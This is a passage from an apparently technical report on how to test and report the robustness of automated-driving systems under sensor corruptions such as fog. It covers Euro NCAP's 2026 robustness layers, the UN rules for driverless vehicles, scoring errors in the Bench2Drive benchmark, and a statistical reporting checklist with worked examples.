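On one view, corruption tests can compare systems and find faults but can't support a claim about road risk. Much of the case for this view comes from Betschinske and colleagues, who found no method that fully replaces road testing and no accepted threshold for how many scenarios are enough. Testing a few values of a parameter, such as five visibility levels, also assumes that nothing unexpected happens between them, which isn't always true. Synthetic weather in simulated sensor data differs from real weather, and the real-car tests showed that this difference can hide failures.

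Others argue that simulated collision rates can support a quantitative safety claim if the scenarios are weighted by exposure and the simulator is validated. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method for this by de Gelder and others, which is to list the scenarios in the operational design domain, measure how often each occurs per hour, simulate the system's response, and add up the expected collisions. They expect such tests to become central, although they think some road driving will remain necessary.

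Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses evidence from both road and simulated driving. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) reports tens of millions of autonomous road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles. The road data have little measurement error but include few rare events. Simulation can cover those events, but simulator errors may affect the results. The most important kinds of event occurred fewer than five to ten times, and a count of five is compatible with a true average from 1.6 to 11.7.

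A safety claim can be about which collisions a vehicle avoids instead of how often it collides. A United Nations regulation of 2021 requires that automated lane-keeping systems cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp propose to count a scenario as foreseeable if drivers meet it more often than a chosen threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.01 times per hour, and a collision as preventable if a model of a skilled, attentive driver would avoid it. Their driver model has an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and ignores vehicles more than 150 m away. They simulate a scenario repeatedly until they are 99% certain whether this driver collides more or less than half the time. Seven identical outcomes are enough, since at an even chance the probability of a given outcome, such as a collision, seven times in a row is 0.5⁷,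 or 0.8%.

For fog, a tester could replace the 150 m with the visibility. A system that hits a stationary car at a visibility of 50 m would fail if such encounters are foreseeable and the attentive driver would have slowed down. Exposure then becomes a yes/no question, but the answer still depends on the threshold for "foreseeable" and on extrapolation. In 63 hours of data, an event that happens 0.01 times per hour would occur 0.6 times on average. Two ways of extrapolating from these data put the lower limit for a foreseeable cut-in at 10% and 42% of the car's own speed.

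The disagreement between the two views depends on whether researchers can limit the errors in the weights and the simulator. They can check their estimates for common events against road data. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a crash rate of 190 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 51 million miles. But if 0.1% of driving is in heavy fog, only 51,000 of those miles would be. They would contain about 0.2 crashes if fog doubled the crash rate, too few to detect, and nearly 200 if it raised the rate 2,000-fold.

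Road data can reveal a weakness in fog that accounts for most of the total risk, but only after that weakness has caused many crashes. A corruption test could find it before the car reaches the road, even if the test can't be used to estimate how many crashes it would cause.

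## What should a robustness report contain?

Official test schemes have begun to cover degraded conditions. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has scored robustness since January 2026, and a United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. Euro NCAP's documents are a good model for how to describe test conditions exactly, but they have no rule for reporting uncertainty in the results, so most of the guidance for the statistical part of a good report has to come from research papers.

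### Robustness in Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP tests driver assistance such as emergency braking, usually on a track with dummy cars, cyclists and pedestrians. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, it added robustness to its assessment because manufacturers could tune a system to a few test configurations, and the system might then perform much worse after a small, realistic change. The old test of a car approaching a braking car had four cases. The new one combines eleven pairs of speeds with seven points of impact.

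About 80% of the points for frontal collisions come from a Standard Range of speeds and impact points. An Extended Range of harder cases provides about 10%, and "robustness layers" provide the other 10%. A layer is one further variation on a standard test. Some examples from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) are:

| Layer | Variation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | a person takes over from the steering robot 4 seconds before impact | track test |
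| Target speed | a crossing pedestrian walks 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower | track test |
| Target heading | a stationary car stands at an angle of −10° or +20° | track test |
| Night | daytime scenarios take place in darkness (1 lux) | manufacturer's data, track test on request |
| Adverse weather | the function stays available in rain, fog, dirt or ice | manufacturer's data |
| Low sun | the function stays available in glare | manufacturer's data |

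The procedure for the track-tested layers is as follows:

1. The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speeds and impact points, usually as a colour from green (no collision) to red.
2. Euro NCAP draws three to five Standard Range combinations per scenario at random, and one layer for which the manufacturer predicted good performance.
3. The laboratory runs these tests with the layer. A difference of 2 km/h in impact speed still counts as agreement, because results vary between laboratories.
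4. If a result is worse than predicted, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test without it. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user fails in all of them.

The robustness points for a scenario are

points = available points × (claimed layers / applicable layers)

and a car can earn them only if it has at least half of the Standard Range points there. Ten layers apply to a pedestrian crossing from the near side, and rain, fog, dirt and ice together make up one of them. If that scenario follows the general 80/10/10 split, all bad weather is worth about 1% of its score.

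Choosing the tests at random after the manufacturer makes its predictions is a strength of this design because the manufacturer can't prepare for particular tests or choose a claim to fit the results. Each scenario gets only a few tests, though. A car that matches its predictions in 80% of the combinations would pass three tests out of three about half the time. The scheme has more than 20 scenarios, so some of this chance variation averages out in the overall rating.

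The rule for repeated runs favours the manufacturer. If a car fails a test without a layer, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that succeeds in 80% of attempts therefore passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8² ≈ 0.93. The same bias arises in a simulator if the tester repeats only the runs that ended badly.

Euro NCAP gives simulated predictions more credit than a manufacturer's unsupported claims. If a car fails two of three Standard Range tests, it keeps a third of the points when the predictions came from approved virtual testing, and none otherwise. If the simulation does not meet the acceptance criteria, the laboratory's results are scored as if the manufacturer had only made a claim.

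### Evidence for fog, glare and dirt

For the layers closest to sensor corruption, the evidence is mostly the manufacturer's own data. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has fields for the distance driven, the shares of night, wet and snowy driving, and the rates of detection and false alarms. Manufacturers may leave fields empty if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive. They also supply at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each claimed layer and type of road user.

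The template has no row for the share of driving in fog, although fog belongs to the weather layer. It also has no field for the number of objects behind a detection rate or for a confidence interval. A detection rate of 99% could mean 99 objects out of 100, with a 95% Wilson interval from 94.6% to 99.8%, or 9,900 out of 10,000, with an interval from 98.8% to 99.2%. Euro NCAP states that it uses the figures to judge whether manufacturers made reasonable efforts to validate the function, not to compare manufacturers.

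Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent for these layers, and that a car can still earn a good rating with limited robustness. They call the reliance on manufacturers' data transitional and expect robustness to count for more in later versions. In their own trials with four cars, which they describe as exploratory and qualitative, they published only whether a variation affected none of the runs, fewer than half, more than half or all of them.

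Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies exact conditions for the variations that laboratories test themselves, such as a pedestrian crossing at 8 km/h. Any laboratory can therefore reproduce the same variation, which is rarely possible with "level 3 fog" from a research benchmark.

### The UN rules and ISO standards

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Two groups of countries voted on identical rules. Members of a 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals under its terms, but a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China does not provide for this.

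Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would take effect in about a month. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that Francois Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal, expected them to take effect in January 2027. If Guichard is right, the rules are adopted but not yet in force in October 2026.

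WAM reports that a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose "no unreasonable risk". Test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the 1998 agreement combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. A developer who includes results from simulated fog in a safety case would presumably have to show that the simulation is credible. The comparison of synthetic and real raindrops on a real car suggests that this may be difficult.

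None of these announcements contains a sample size, a confidence level or a maximum collision rate. The acceptance criterion "no unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, so a developer who relies on collision rates has to justify the threshold it chooses and account for the uncertainty in its results.

ISO 21448, ISO 34502 (on evaluating safety with test scenarios) and ISO/PAS 8800 (on artificial intelligence in road vehicles) address the safety of a vehicle or its systems. A corruption test is one of many pieces of evidence about that safety.

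### When the benchmark itself is wrong

A benchmark's software can also distort results, so a report has to identify the version and settings. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly rewards standing still and traced the problem to several errors. The comfort check, which comes from nuPlan, compares acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and rotation with limits based on human driving.

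- nuPlan's calculation assumes 10 measurements per second, but CARLA records 20, so the calculated jerk was twice as large as it should have been.
- The limits for rotation are in radians, and CARLA reports degrees, which made the values about 57 times too large.
- The program smoothed the rotation speed and compared it with the limit for rotational acceleration.
- It smoothed the data over only 0.35 seconds, while nuPlan uses 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 for jerk, so noise in the data looked like rough driving.

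Because of these errors, the program rated almost every second of actual driving as uncomfortable. It also scored each second separately, so every second after a car had stopped permanently counted as comfortable.

The researchers first corrected the calculation. They then divided each route into 100 sections of equal length, so that a stationary car gains nothing. Some of the scores for eight systems were:

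| System | Original comfort score | Calculation corrected | Scored by distance | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 1st, 5th |
| UniAD | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 2nd, 2nd |
| SimLingo | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 3rd, 8th |
| Orion | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 7th, 1st |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 8th, 4th |

The correlation between comfort and time spent standing still fell from 0.97 to 0.66 after the first correction and to 0.06 after the second. With the original comfort score, systems with better driving scores also appeared to drive more roughly (r = −0.73). This relationship disappeared with the corrected score and after allowing for differences in speed, though eight systems are too few to rule out a weak one.

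The navigation errors matter more for corruption tests. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle from the model's planned path and another that points towards a target on the route. If the second angle is smaller, or if the car has strayed too far, the controller uses it instead of the first. In some scenarios, this happened in more than half of frames. The route target was also much further away than in training. For UniAD, the median distance was 64.6 m in the test and 4.9 m in the training data.

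Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran two models on the ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, first with each model's own steering and then also with targets closer to those in training. They compared the models with a program that uses no sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target.

| | Default settings | Model's own steering | Own steering and corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
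| UniAD, driving score | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD, driving score | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Program without sensors | 48.6 | | |

With ten routes, VAD's seven-point gain could easily be due to chance. UniAD's 34-point loss is probably too large to be due to chance, and its successful routes fell from three to none.

A controller that steers along the route can hide the effect of a corruption. If noise ruins the model's planned path, the controller may still keep the car in its lane, and the model will look robust. Under the default settings, even a severe fault could lower the driving score only slightly. If UniAD lost all its cameras and then drove like the program without sensors, its score would fall by only about five points.

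### An analysis worth copying

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared driving models before and after a change meant to raise their benchmark score, in most cases further training. They did not test corruptions, but their data have the same structure as a corruption study, with two conditions, the same scenes in both and many measures. Their analysis for NAVSIM has five steps:

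1. Calculate the change in each measure for every scene.
2. Resample the scenes 2,000 times to obtain a 95% interval for the average change.
3. Calculate a second interval by resampling whole driving logs, with all their scenes.
4. Apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether increases or decreases dominate. Adjust the p-values with Holm's correction.
5. Mark a change in the results table with † if either interval includes zero, if the two intervals point in different directions, or if the adjusted p-value is not below 0.05.

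The correction covers 42, 30 or 24 tests, depending on the group of measures. These numbers stay the same when the main table omits some results, so leaving out a measure does not make the others look more significant.

Three results show why the analysis needs more than one criterion:

| Model and measure | Average change | Interval by scene | Interval by log | Adjusted p | Marked † |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
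| ReCogDrive-2B, PDM Score | +0.042 | 0.038 to 0.046 | 0.035 to 0.050 | < 0.0001 | no |
| Qwen-Drive, driving in the right direction | −0.001 | −0.002 to just below 0 | −0.003 to 0 | 0.013 | yes |
| NoRD, distance from its own plan | +0.003 m | −0.007 to 0.013 | −0.013 to 0.019 | < 0.0001 | yes |

For ReCogDrive, the interval by log is nearly twice as wide as the one by scene, but the gain is clear either way. The change for Qwen-Drive would count as significant if the scenes were independent, but not after allowing for shared logs. For NoRD, the p-value is tiny although the average barely changed. This can happen when many scenes change slightly in one direction and a few change a lot in the other. The p-value is then evidence that something changed, but not that the average got worse.

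The table marks 8 of its 63 changes as unsupported. A corruption study could use the same layout, with a row for each corruption and the change from the clean condition in each cell.

As Zhu and colleagues state, the intervals cover variation between scenes and logs, but not between training runs.

The study also shows why a report should describe how the simulator turns a planned path into motion. In closed-loop tests on the same 288 scenes, further training raised Qwen-Drive's score by 0.136 when a simulated controller and vehicle followed the path, but lowered it by 0.388 when the simulator moved the car directly along the planned positions. The measured effect of a sensor corruption could depend on this setting just as strongly.

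Pass/fail measures can also hide a change. NAVSIM's comfort check failed in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, so its score would hardly change if a corruption made the steering jerkier but kept it within the limits. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the continuous measurements beside such scores.

### The checklist

The last column shows whether a published source follows or requests the practice. "Recommended" marks items, or parts of items, that go beyond these sources. None of the sources contains the whole list.

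| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the corruption program and its parameters at each level | The same level number means different things in different benchmarks | Published: Euro NCAP, *DRIVE-C* |
| Version of the benchmark, controller settings, and how the planned path becomes motion | These can change a score more than a corruption does | Published: Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues |
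| Unit of analysis, and the number of scenes or logs behind it | Hundreds of frames can come from a few events | Published: Xiong and colleagues |
| Counts beside every percentage | A 38% fall in the collision rate can be a difference of 11 overlaps | Published: Li and colleagues |
| Paired table with both discordant counts | The same two collision rates can be strong or weak evidence | Published: *NeutronGym* |
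| Confidence intervals and the method behind them | The textbook formula fails for rare collisions, and treating frames as independent makes intervals too narrow | Published: Zhu and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues |
| Seeds and repeats, listed separately for training, simulator, model and corruption | "Three seeds" can mean three trained models or three drives by one model | Recommended |
| Invalid outputs and crashed runs in each condition | A system can lower its collision rate by returning no path | Published in part: *RoboDriveVLM*. Recommended: count them as failures |
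| Every configuration tried, and how the tester chose one | The best of several results is usually too good, as in the ten-route study | Published in part: Li and colleagues. Recommended: choose on separate routes |
| Main comparison, fixed before the runs, and the correction for the others | With 50 tests, a few will look significant by chance | Published: correction in Zhu and colleagues. Recommended: one main comparison |
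| Clean performance, and a run with blank images | A ratio alone favours systems that drive badly on clean data, and a system that ignores its cameras looks robust | Published: Windmann and colleagues, Fauzan and Surya |
| Collisions, permanent stops and successes as separate outcomes | A car that stops in fog rarely collides | Recommended |
| Limits of the claim | Readers may take a rate on hazardous routes for a rate on the road | Published: Palao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues |

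Testers need to decide before the test begins how to count runs that end without a result because the simulator crashes. Suppose this happens in 10 of 220 foggy runs, and the car collides in 22 of the other 210. The collision rate is 10.5% if the tester leaves out the missing runs, 10.0% if none of them are counted as collisions and 14.5% if all of them are. Publishing the lowest and highest possible values shows how much the missing runs matter. Repeating those runs with the same seeds is better still, if the tester does so in both conditions.

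Missing runs can change the denominator of a success rate without readers being told. The results table by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues covers 220 routes, but five of its eight success rates can't come from 220 routes. For example, the table gives UniAD 10.96%, but 24 successes out of 220 would be 10.91% and 25 would be 11.36%. UniAD's rate fits 24 out of 219, and VAD's 17.89% fits 39 out of 218, so a route or two probably produced no result. This hardly affects the comparison of the systems, but a corruption that slows down or crashes the software could remove many more runs, and probably not at random.

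The simplest way to cover most of the list is to publish a file with one line per run. Each line would contain the route, condition, severity level, seeds, outcome and why the run ended. With 220 routes and 61 conditions, the file has 13,420 lines, few enough for any spreadsheet. Other researchers can then calculate paired tables, cluster intervals or a different summary without rerunning the routes.

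A robustness report should also include position and speed logs, which are needed to calculate comfort scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues had to rerun all eight systems because no earlier release included these logs. Researchers who keep their logs can correct their comfort scores without new simulations.

### One sentence, rewritten

"Collisions rose from 4.5% to 10% in fog." A reader of this sentence can't tell how dense the fog was, whether the percentages refer to frames or routes, or whether both runs used the same routes. The invented example of 220 routes, with some further invented details, could read like this in full:

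> We drove one released version of the system on the 220 Bench2Drive routes (version 0.0.4) in clear weather and in simulated fog with a visibility of 100 m (extinction coefficient 0.03 per metre, 5% contrast threshold, same value for cameras and lidar). The model steered without help from the default controller. Both runs used the same traffic seed for each route, and a route with several collisions counts once. The car collided on 10 routes in clear weather (4.5%, 95% Wilson interval 2.5% to 8.2%) and on 22 in fog (10.0%, 6.7% to 14.7%), an increase of 5.5 percentage points (95% interval for paired data 2.2 to 8.7, exact McNemar test p = 0.002). It collided in both conditions on 9 routes, only in fog on 13, only in clear weather on 1, and in neither on 197. The car stopped for good on 4 routes in clear weather and on 9 in fog. We chose this comparison before the runs and tested no other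 configuration of the system. A second clear-weather run with new traffic seeds also had 10 collisions, 8 of them on the same routes as the first. The software crashed in three foggy runs, which we repeated with the same seeds, and in no clear-weather runs. The intervals treat the routes as independent and do not cover variation between training runs. The result applies to this model, these routes and this simulated fog, which we have not compared with real fog. It is not an estimate of collisions per kilometre on the road.

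An abstract can give the essentials in one sentence: "In simulated fog with 100 m visibility, the car collided on 22 of 220 routes, compared with 10 on the same routes in clear weather (increase 5.5 points, 95% interval 2.2 to 8.7)." The rest can go in the methods section or an appendix.

### When the result is inconclusive

Suppose that the same system also drives the routes with faint camera noise and collides on 13 of them. It collides only with noise on 5 routes and only in the clean condition on 2. McNemar's test gives p = 0.45. Many papers would describe the system as robust to faint noise, or write that the noise had no effect. The data support a weaker statement:

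> With faint noise, the car collided on 13 of 220 routes, compared with 10 in the clean condition. It collided on 5 routes only with noise and on 2 only without it. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has a 95% interval from −1.0 to 3.7. The test does not show that the noise raises the collision rate, but it does not rule out an increase from 4.5% to about 8%.

The tester can also report how many routes a conclusive test would need. If the true difference were 1.4 points and the share of discordant pairs stayed the same, about 1,340 routes would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

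A claim that the noise makes no relevant difference depends on the equivalence margin. The 90% interval here runs from −0.6 to 3.3 points, so the two conditions would count as equivalent under the ±5-point margin that Sheng and colleagues used for robot arms. But the clean collision rate is only 4.5%, so a system that collided twice as often with noise would also count as equivalent under that margin. A margin of ±2 points would be more sensible for a rate this low, and the result would then be inconclusive.
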